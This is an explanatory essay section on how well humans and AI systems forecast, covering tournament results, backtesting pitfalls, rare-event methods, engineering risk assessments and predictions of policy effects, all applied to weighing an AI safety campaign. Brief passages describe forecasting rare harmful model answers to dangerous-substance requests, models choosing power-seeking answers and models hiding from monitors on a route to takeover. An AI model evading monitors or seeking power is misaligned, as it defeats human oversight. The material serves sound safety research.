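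Dominus also found that half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and that forecasters improved on the market price least for those questions. One reason is that the Brier score leaves little room for improvement there. If a market correctly prices an event at 2%, its expected score is already below 0.02.

Live contests on shared questions avoid the problem of the old human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran one from January to April 2026. Ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 questions that the AI systems also answered, and the site hid their forecasts so that nobody could copy them. The professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead in the summer round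 was 0.26 points, which is also well within the range of chance.

A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the lead had been 20 points. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while a lead of 0.26 points means about 0.26% less.

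Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer round. But in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup lasts four months, and the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best. It is safe to conclude from these results that AI systems and human forecasters are roughly equal on short-range questions.

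### Testing forecasters on the past

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test a model on past events and try to restrict it to what people knew beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this goes wrong.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2025 a tester asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, a question first posed in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can grade the question in 2025 only if she has already died. A model that knows the date can therefore infer that the answer is no. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

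Search engines also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable, because developers may add later material during further training.

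ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid these leaks by asking about future events, but live contests still have some of the other problems. A forecaster who wants to come first can guess the outcome of one event that influences many questions, such as a presidential election, and answer those questions as if the guess were certain. With many entrants, the winner may be someone who happened to guess right.

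Average scores also hide skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing useful about the common ones gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only how often the rare events happen, but is moderately good on the common ones, gets about 0.10 and wins, so choosing by average score alone would select the wrong person to forecast rare events.

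A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If one of 100 cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but much more informative. Similarly, someone who assigned the average prevention and causation probabilities to every safety campaign might be well calibrated without knowing which campaigns to support.

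### Events that never yield feedback

Tournament organisers use scores to find good forecasters and help them improve. The Good Judgment Project identified superforecasters by ranking people on questions with known answers, and Metaculus selects its professionals and its AI team similarly. Developers can give an AI system a snapshot of old data, see how well it forecasts, change its instructions and run it again. An advocate cannot test estimates of *p* and *c* in any of these ways, because nobody will ever observe what would have happened otherwise.

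The advocate would have to hope that skill on questions with answers carries over to questions without them. People who cite the tournament record in support of altruistic guesses rely on the same hope. There is some reason to expect this, because two findings seem to reflect a general skill. Friedman and colleagues found little relationship between a question's region or topic and how precisely people could answer it, and superforecasters generally stayed ahead in later years. But every question in the study eventually had an answer, so the researchers could not test how far the skill extends beyond such questions.

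Forecasters have done badly on questions close to those an advocate needs answered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the essay's example, top human forecasters and AI systems in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One such miss is compatible with good calibration, but forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together when forecasters share a mistaken view of how fast it is advancing. Longer-range forecasts will take years to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score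 only 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

Forecasters' disagreements also matter more when the probabilities are small. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. If no treaty follows, their Brier scores will differ by less than 0.0004. But if the treaty is one step in a chain of events that prevents a takeover, choosing one forecast over the other changes *p* by a factor of 2.2.

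Better forecasters could still help with the parts of the problem that yield feedback. Tournaments already ask questions about AI companies much like whether a developer will adopt a test by a certain date or delay a release after a bad result. AI systems also make such forecasts cheap. One of the two services charged Alexander $8 for a five-minute answer to another question. More accurate answers would narrow the range for *a*, the chance that the campaign is decisive, but the estimate for the last step to a takeover would still be a guess.

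The sign of the expected impact depends on *q*, the chance that a decisive campaign changes the outcome for the better. Tournaments do test probabilities of this size. If superforecasters could judge *q* as finely as they judge elections, they could tell two thirds from one half, though not 51% from 50%. But nobody can check whether they judge *q* that finely, and the same problem applies to *p* and *c*.

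Forecasters can at least check whether their own answers are consistent. A forecaster's estimate of takeover risk with the campaign, minus their estimate without it, must equal *c* − *p*. An AI system can answer far more of these overlapping questions than a person could. Paleka and colleagues describe the models they studied as not very consistent, so such checks would probably catch some bad estimates. They would not catch a forecaster who swapped *p* and *c* throughout, because that forecaster's answers would still be consistent.

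## Forecasts of rare events

DiGiovanni's footnote cites *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, a 2010 review by Goodwin and Wright of the methods organisations use to anticipate rare events with large effects, such as the financial crisis of 2008. Goodwin and Wright conclude that every method has serious weaknesses for this purpose. But they accept that some small probabilities can be calculated exactly, and give an example that is smaller than one in 10 million.

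### Two senses of predictability

In the UK national lottery, players picked six numbers out of 49. Each possible set had a chance of exactly 1 in 13,983,816 of winning, so anyone who tried to predict the winning set would almost certainly be wrong. The draw is very unpredictable if predictability means how narrowly the possible outcomes are spread, but perfectly predictable if it means how well calibrated a forecaster can be, because the chance of each outcome is known exactly.

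Goodwin and Wright are interested in calibration, because people can make rational decisions with a reliable probability even when it is very low. A county with a reliable estimate of its earthquake risk can spend a sensible amount on preparation. Likewise, the advocate needs to know only how likely the campaign is to be decisive, for better or worse.

The lottery forecaster doesn't need a record of past draws, because every ball is equally likely to be drawn. The advocate can't assume that the possible actions of companies, governments and AI models are equally likely, and has to estimate *p* and *c* some other way.

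### Six causes of poor calibration

Most forecasters look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose frequency they can use to estimate the chance of a new one. The first cause of poor calibration that Goodwin and Wright list is that this set may be too small. There have been enough terrorist attacks to predict roughly how many will occur in a year, but there are no past cases for estimating the chance that the Gulf Stream will stop within 20 years. The second cause is that the set may be out of date, or may lack extreme events because they are so rare that none has happened yet.

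Even a long record may contain only one or two extremes. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) reports a talk by Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey about magnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. The storms of 1859 and 1921 each look like a once-in-500-years event, yet they came 62 years apart. If the 500-year figure were right, the chance of two or more such storms between 1859 and 2022 would be about 4%, which suggests that they are more frequent. But that count starts in the year of a storm. If it starts in 1860 instead, it includes only one storm, and the chance of at least one under the 500-year figure is about 28%.

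Forecasters may also use the wrong statistical model. Many financial models assume that changes in share prices follow a bell curve. On Black Monday in 1987, the market fell by 20 standard deviations. If price changes followed a bell curve, a fall that large would be unlikely to happen even once in billions of lifetimes of the universe.

The fourth cause is confusing correlation with causation. Companies that run many safety tests might have fewer accidents only because careful companies both test more and take other precautions. A forecaster who attributed the difference to the tests would overestimate how much one more test could reduce the risk of an accident.

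When data are scarce, people rely on judgement, which has its own biases. They overrate events that are easy to recall and may assign almost no probability to events that have never happened. They also neglect overall frequencies. In a survey that Goodwin and Wright cite, more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although as few as 33% of new businesses survive. People also anchor on the probability of a single step. If each of 100 independent components has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only about 1 in 38,000, but people tend to overestimate it because they start from the 90%.

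The last cause is frame blindness, Goodwin and Wright's term for setting up a problem in a way that leaves out something important. One of them ran a planning exercise for the mortgage business of a large European bank a few months before the American sub-prime crisis. None of the directors recognised anything that could lead to such a crisis, and the bank was considering more sub-prime lending.

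All six problems could affect an estimate of *p* or *c*. No takeover has ever happened, and experience with older AI models may not apply to newer ones. An advocate who thinks of the campaign as being about testing may also never consider how it would affect competition between companies.

### How the forecasting methods fare

Goodwin and Wright compare eight methods, including the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, panellists forecast anonymously, see the panel's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

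| Method | Possible advantage for rare events | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecasting | Avoids biased handling of the data | Needs many relevant cases and often underestimates extremes |
| Expert judgement | Can work with few cases | Experts get little feedback on rare events |
| Decomposition into steps | Replaces a tiny probability with larger ones | The steps may omit the route that matters |
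| Structured analogies | Makes better use of a few similar cases | Draws attention away from unprecedented events |
| Adjusting a statistical forecast | Allows for special circumstances | People adjust too often and misjudge the amount |
| Delphi | Panellists can challenge each other's reasoning | Most panels exchange only numbers |
| Prediction markets | Respond quickly to news | Someone must think of the event before anyone can trade on it |
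| Scenario planning | Explores several possible futures | Often repeats current worries, and gives no probabilities |

Decomposition matters most for the advocate, because it is the method used when multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. Goodwin and Wright think it may be particularly helpful for very rare events. People find it hard to tell 0.00001 from 0.0000001, but they may have good data on the more common events that would have to come first. The method can still fail if the forecaster is wrong about how the event would come about.

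Experts judge best when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters do. Life insurance underwriters lack such feedback because a policyholder may die 20 years after being insured. Trainee underwriters learn by matching the judgements of senior colleagues, and in one study experienced underwriters did little better than lay people. Advocates get even less feedback, so agreement among experienced advocates is weak evidence that their estimates are right.

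The Delphi method has the best record in direct comparisons. In one review, it beat simple averages of independent judgements in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. However, many of the studies used students and simplified tasks. A method can also improve forecasts in general without making them reliable for rare events.

Prediction markets have done well on questions with a few likely outcomes, such as elections and the Oscars, but Goodwin and Wright found less evidence about rare events. Markets will probably price very unlikely events badly, because betting against them earns little. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens within a year, and it trades at one cent when the true chance is one in a million. A trader who bets against the event ties up 99 cents for a year to gain one cent, a return of about 1%. If a savings account pays more than that, few traders will make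 the bet, and the price can stay 10,000 times too high.

### Two remedies, and how far the review supports DiGiovanni

No method removes all six problems, so Goodwin and Wright recommend two remedies. The first is for organisations to protect themselves against bad surprises while staying able to benefit from good ones, for example by holding spare capital, buying insurance, diversifying, and keeping investments flexible. Engineers similarly design buildings to survive earthquakes without predicting when they will strike. The second remedy is for forecasters to challenge their own thinking. One member of a Delphi panel could be assigned to give very different forecasts and criticise everyone else's reasons, or one group in a planning exercise could attack another's scenario.

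Protection is harder for the advocate than for a company, because the campaign itself might cause the disaster. Protection also costs money, and it is hard to decide how much to buy without judging, at least tacitly, how likely the disaster is. Some specialists in extreme risk doubt that better probability estimates would help much. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, asks for proof that such estimates bring decision makers real benefits, and says that most decision makers are poorly equipped to use probabilities in practice.

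The advocate can use the second remedy by asking a well-informed critic to argue that the campaign would do more harm than good. The evidence for such exercises is mostly about how people feel afterwards. In the study that Goodwin and Wright describe, groups that used structured disagreement rated their recommendations more highly, but this does not show that they were more accurate.

DiGiovanni can fairly cite the review for the claim that no general method gives reliable probabilities for events without a good reference class or a well-understood mechanism. But much of the review explains why methods might fail, without measuring how badly they do. It also predates the forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015. Goodwin and Wright cite an earlier collection of 82,361 forecasts by political and economic experts, who they say did worse than chance. Superforecasters have since done much better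 on short-range questions, though not on tiny probabilities.

The review also addresses a different failure from the one in DiGiovanni's footnote. Goodwin and Wright worry most about events that nobody has thought of, which people in effect treat as having zero probability. The advocate has already thought of a takeover, although perhaps not of every way the campaign could affect one. Goodwin and Wright also do not discuss whether people can tell which of two rare events is more likely, which is what the advocate needs to know.

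### Extrapolating from the largest probabilities

A rare event is easier to predict when it is the extreme end of something common enough to measure. The vote margin plays this role for tied elections. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found an equivalent for dangerous answers from language models. A developer might test a model on a thousand requests, while users send it billions, so a failure too rare to appear in the test may still happen after release. The method works as follows:

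1. Collect a sample of requests like those that users will make, such as 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making chlorine gas.
2. For each request, find the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. The researchers could often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigned to each word, without waiting for it to give one.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities. Convert each probability *P* to a score, −log(−log *P*), and plot the score against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
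4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer requests. The score at one in 100,000 indicates the worst request to expect among 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous request in 100 succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous request in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60.

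Jones and colleagues tried the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so much larger that the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the sampled requests, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

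Another of their tests is closer to the advocate's problem because it required choosing the larger of two probabilities that were often very small. Suppose someone with a fixed budget, looking for the request most likely to get a harmful answer, can generate many requests with a cheap model or fewer with a better model that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Across 223 versions of this choice, following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always using the model that was more often the right choice. When the two true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

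These results are some evidence that people can sometimes predict or compare very small probabilities. But the researchers had at least 100 measurements from each model and still chose wrongly about a fifth of the time when the gap was more than a hundredfold. They also assumed that users would keep making the same kinds of requests, although attackers adapt. They extrapolated at most to a set about 1,000 times as large as the sample.

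The researchers also predicted how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. A similar approach might help with one step in the advocate's chain, estimating how often a model will try to hide from its monitors, but not with the later steps, which depend on companies' decisions.

### When engineers underestimated disasters

Nuclear and space engineers use a form of decomposition called probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways a system could fail, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the results. In a few cases, enough accidents have happened to compare with the predictions.

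The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full assessment of this kind. It predicted that the core of an American commercial reactor would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counted three core-melt accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

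Three accidents are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,700. Only one of the three reactors was American, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the study. The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. According to Benjamin and colleagues, only Fukushima resulted from a kind of risk that the analysts had recognised. Operators at Three Mile Island lacked adequate instruments, which the study had not allowed for, and those at Chernobyl made errors outside the scope of risk assessments at the time. The study's estimate may have been roughly right for the causes it covered but too low for the overall risk.

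Predictions for the Space Shuttle varied more. One put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at 1 in 35 per flight, and another put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. After the loss of Challenger and Columbia, NASA analysts used what they had learned to recalculate the risk of earlier flights, and they put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* outlines this method. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before the Challenger disaster was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown then.

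The later models appear much more accurate. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85 per flight in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, close to the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But the analysts built that model after both accidents, so the agreement is not an independent test. The record would also fit any risk from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 18.

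The Shuttle's history includes an example of the harm the advocate worries about, in which a rule with a good purpose made a disaster more likely in a way its supporters had little reason to consider. In the late 1990s a government directive required NASA to stop using Freon when it applied insulating foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank. Unexpectedly, more pieces of foam then broke off and hit the Shuttle, and the retrospective analysis found that the change raised the total risk of losing the vehicle by about 80%. In 2003 a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing, and the Shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

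Engineers gradually find such routes by watching things go wrong. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each unexpected problem once they knew its cause. Delta rockets, which built on an earlier design, had almost no hidden risk at the start. Soviet engineers developed the Molniya and Soyuz rockets in a great hurry, and these began with about ten times the risk expected from known problems alone. An irreversible takeover would leave no chance to learn this way.

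Omitting a route always makes the estimated probability too low. If the advocate misses helpful and harmful routes in equal proportion, the sign of *p* − *c* will still be right. But people who design a campaign have usually thought hard about how it could help, and they may know less about how it could do harm. In that case, they will underestimate *c* more than *p*.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

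Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew a general lesson about such errors in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument yields a very small probability, the chance that the argument itself is flawed may be much larger. The probability of an event is then:

P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(flawed) × P(event if flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of error alone adds one in a million to the risk. The overall probability is therefore about 1,000 times the calculated figure, and working out that figure to more decimal places would not make the estimate more accurate.

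The last term is the weak point because it requires an estimate of how likely the event is if the argument fails, and there is often little evidence for that estimate. A flawed argument also doesn't always imply a higher probability. For example, a lottery might be rigged, but a player who doesn't know which numbers the cheat prefers still has no reason to change the estimate of 1 in 13,983,816 for a particular ticket.

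The same formula gives the effect of model error on the campaign's estimates. The earlier best guesses were 10⁻⁷ for *p* and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for *c*. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind them is badly flawed, and both probabilities would be one in a million in that case, the overall figures become about 1.45 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.98 × 10⁻⁷. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5, but *p* is still larger, and the difference between them shrinks by only 5%.

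The expected effect changes sign only if the errors are harmful on average. With the same 5% chance of a flaw, the campaign does harm in expectation if *c* would exceed *p* by more than about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the flawed case. That is only about one in a million, but it is 19 times the amount by which *p* exceeded *c* in the original argument. So a flaw in the argument could easily make the estimated size of the effect meaningless, but a critic who concludes that it also reverses the sign needs some reason to think that what the advocate has missed is mostly harmful. The Freon episode shows one way that could happen, but it doesn't show that hidden effects are usually harmful.

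### How the question changes the answer

Even people with settled opinions may give very different numbers depending on how someone asks for them. The organisers of the 2022 existential-risk tournament also surveyed members of the public. When these people first answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, according to Karger, who helped run the tournament, in the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. That estimate was between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

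The researchers then showed the same people several unlikely events with their probabilities and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

The second set of questions changed both the format and the information, so the comparison does not show how much each change lowered the answers. The lower answers are not necessarily better. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small. At the time of the interview, the researchers had not repeated this with superforecasters or experts, who may have firmer opinions and more practice with probabilities.

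*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of various hazards. A risk ladder lists familiar risks in order of probability for people to use as comparisons. Answers in the form "1 in x" differed greatly from answers in the form "x in 100,000", and neither a ladder nor a few comparison risks reduced the difference. However, comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events.

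Learning the probability of each route to an outcome can also make people think the outcome less likely, apparently because each probability is low. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments on this effect in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of it. An advocate who lists a dozen unlikely ways for a campaign to cause harm could still make this mistake, and should add up the probabilities instead of judging the total by feel.

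Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have begun to look for better ways to ask people for very small probabilities. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) notes that people tend to treat a tiny probability as zero or, once they think about it, give it too much weight. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answers. Karger said in 2024 that an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had found some ways of asking more accurate than others, but that it had included only a few hundred participants by then.

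Karger tried one way of improving such estimates, comparison with a known risk, on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first put the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. A single example proves little, and the comparison helped because both risks have known rates and she had some idea which was greater.

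Changes of format matter most to the advocate if they affect *p* and *c* differently. Someone who estimated *p* as a percentage and *c* as "1 in X" could easily create a difference larger than any real one. Using the same format for both removes that error, but someone who gives the lowest available number for both will make them look equal without having compared them. Asking directly for *q*, the chance that a decisive campaign does good, is probably better because people can state it as an ordinary percentage.

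## Forecasts of what an action will change

Even when *q* is an ordinary percentage, it is a judgement about an effect. Most tournament questions are about events, and someone can forecast an event well and still be wrong about an effect. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, give an example from a study in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and recorded how many were returned. Economists predicted return rates of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for wallets with $13 and 66% for wallets with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. They were exactly right about the wallets with $94, but they expected that including $94 would lower the return rate by three percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27.

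### Why effects are harder to score

Anyone can score a forecast of an event by checking whether the event happens, but a forecast of an effect also depends on an outcome that nobody observes. In a randomised trial, the control group stands in for that outcome, so researchers can compare forecasts with the measured average effect.

When there is no control group, someone also has to forecast what would have happened without the action, and people who know the setting can get this badly wrong. In a study of migration described on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, local experts greatly overestimated the control group's migration rate. If the study had relied on their estimate instead of a control group, the estimated effect would have been wrong by the same amount.

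*Forecasted Treatment Effects* proposes a method for estimating the effects of policies that have no control group. The method extends the trend in each person's outcomes from before the policy and compares that forecast with what happened afterwards. For these forecasts, being unbiased matters more than being accurate, because unbiased errors cancel out when averaged over many people. An AI safety advocate has only one world to observe and no earlier series of AI takeovers to extend, so errors can't be averaged out in this way.

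### A trial that changed almost nothing

In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (2023), Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked 280 academics, students and research staff in the United States and Pakistan to predict the results of a political experiment. Members of a provincial assembly in Pakistan recorded phone messages for their constituents, and some messages included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. Some households later got a second call that mentioned what the politician had done in response, while others got a generic thank-you.

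The forecasters predicted how the calls would change people's opinions of the politician and the government, and their readiness to hold politicians to account. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Comparison | Outcome | Average forecast | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call against no call | Opinion of the politician | 0.09 | 0.02 |
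| First call against no call | Opinion of the government | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| First call against no call | Accountability | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Responsive call against generic call | Opinion of the politician | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Responsive call against generic call | Opinion of the government | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Responsive call against generic call | Accountability | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The forecasts were far too high. Predicting no effect every time would have been wrong by at most 0.02, while the average forecast was wrong by 0.05 to 0.12. Three of the measured effects are slightly positive and two slightly negative, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the trial can't show how often forecasters got the sign right.

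The forecasters also predicted two steps needed for the calls to work. On average, they expected 49% of households to answer the phone and 51% of those to answer the question. The actual figures were 73% and 24%. Multiplying the two steps gives a forecast that 25% of households would answer the question, compared with an actual rate of 17%, so the errors partly cancelled. Errors in an advocate's chain of probabilities might also partly cancel, but the advocate can't check whether they do.

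An earlier pilot of the same programme had also found no effect. Ahrenshop and colleagues showed some participants this result, with other information about the pilot, before asking them to predict how many people would answer the question. Among participants who said they did not know the research field, those who saw the result predicted a rate 16 percentage points lower than similar participants who did not. Among those who said they knew the field, the predictions hardly differed. This is worrying for anyone who relies on experienced advocates, but it comes from a single trial in which any optimist was bound to do badly.

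### Ranking treatments and predicting their size

Forecasters did much better in an experiment designed to test them, reported in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016). Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. The researchers varied one paragraph of the instructions to create 18 treatments, such as a bonus for every 100 points, a comparison with other workers or a donation to charity. They showed forecasters the average scores in three treatments and asked them to predict the other 15.

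The average forecast of 208 academic experts was off by 5% of the typical score, and its correlation with the actual scores was 0.77. A typical expert was off by 8%, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. Senior, highly cited and specialist researchers did no better than other experts.

Students, and especially online workers, made larger errors than the experts. But they ranked the treatments just as well, because they were mostly wrong about the general level of the scores, which doesn't affect the order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, individuals in every group scored about 0.4. The experts' average forecast scored 0.83, and the online workers' scored 0.95. If forecasts and results both follow bell curves, a score of 0.4 means that about 64% of pairs of treatments are in the right order, and 0.83 means about 82%.

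The sign of *p* − *c* also depends on which takeover risk is larger, the one with the campaign or the one without it. It is somewhat encouraging, then, that people can get the order of effects right even when they are wrong about the sizes. But the key-pressing task was unusually easy to think about. Forecasters could try it themselves, they had three results to start from, and no treatment was likely to have effects outside the ten minutes.

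### Optimism in larger collections

Government programmes provide a less artificial test. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 trials of nudges, which are small changes in how people are offered a choice, such as a reworded letter. The trials covered 23 million people and were run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what was wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results.

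Most of the academics and practitioners who predicted the nudge units' results overestimated them. They were right that the average effect was positive, but this was easy to predict because every nudge was meant to have one. People who worked on nudges themselves were almost perfectly calibrated. They had presumably seen the results of many similar trials, which is the kind of feedback that Goodwin and Wright think experts need.

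The broadest evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and other people predict the findings. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed its first 100 projects, with 53,298 forecasts, and had results for 66 of them. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects were larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but specialists in the relevant field were no more accurate than other academics. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

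Preliminary figures on predicting an effect's direction are less encouraging. In an early version of their review, which covers 104 papers, Evans and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between average forecasts and measured effects. If both followed bell curves centred on zero, forecasts at that correlation would have the right sign about 59% of the time. Real forecasts and effects are mostly positive, so the true share could be higher even if forecasters were no more skilled. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average forecast was at least 50% for 75% of the events that happened and for 43% of those that didn't.

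*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) found that, across five studies, 640 behavioural scientists predicted results no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often worse. This is easier to reconcile with the other findings than it seems, because a forecaster who makes larger errors than the "no effect" rule can still be better at choosing between programmes. Suppose that three programmes have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a forecaster predicts 5, 10 and 15. The forecaster has ranked them perfectly, but someone who predicted zero for all three would have much smaller errors.

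### Choosing the better of two policies

The economist Nicholas Otis tested how well forecasters can choose between policies. In a talk, *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, he described 161 pairs of policies from seven large trials and more than 9,000 predictions by 863 forecasters, mostly economists and doctoral students. In one trial, in Sweden, a payment of about $24 raised the Covid-19 vaccination rate by just over four percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7 points.

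Otis drew random groups of forecasters, averaged each group's predictions, and checked whether the group had ranked the two policies correctly. On the Swedish pair, individuals were right 55% of the time, groups of ten 95%, and groups of 30 almost always. The next table gives the average across all seven trials and, separately, for pairs whose effects clearly differed.

| Forecasters | All pairs | Pairs with clearly different effects |
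|---|---|---|
| One person | 65% | – |
| Group of 10 | 82% | 88% |
| Group of 30 | 86% | 92% |

These are the best available figures on whether people can tell which of two actions will do more. They are less certain than figures from 161 independent pairs would be, because many pairs share a policy and Otis did not adjust for the overlap. Individual accuracy also varied a lot between trials and was close to chance for nudges to wear masks.

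Averaging helps only when people make different mistakes. If most experts are wrong about a pair in the same way, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong policy. Groups of 30 were right 86% of the time. If each expert had an independent 65% chance of being right on every pair, a majority vote of 29 would be right about 95% of the time. Votes and averages aren't quite the same, but the gap suggests that the experts shared some errors. If the advocate asked 30 colleagues about the campaign and they had all learned about AI risk from the same people, their agreement would add little evidence.

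Evans and colleagues ran a similar test on the studies in their review. Some ways of combining forecasts identified the better policy more often than chance, which is a weaker result than Otis's.

Language models could make such forecasts much more cheaply. The forecasts are hard to test, because a model trained on a published trial can recall the result instead of predicting it. Paleka and colleagues found the same problem in tests on past events. Evans and colleagues have explored benchmarking human forecasters against a language model whose knowledge of the literature ends at the date of the human forecasts. The fairest test would use unpublished trials. Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench does not establish that models can predict the effects of actions, since its questions are about events.

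### Long-run effects and simulated histories

Most of these trials measured effects soon after the treatment. Researchers have begun to collect forecasts of longer-run effects. Otis mentions one example, a community development programme in Sierra Leone, in an article for a research-transparency group. The economist Chris Blattman surveyed experts before a ten-year follow-up of a successful programme against violence. He told the Social Science Prediction Platform that both the experts' predictions and the programme's results surprised his team. Such studies are slow because researchers must keep track of the same people for years, including those who never took part in the programme.

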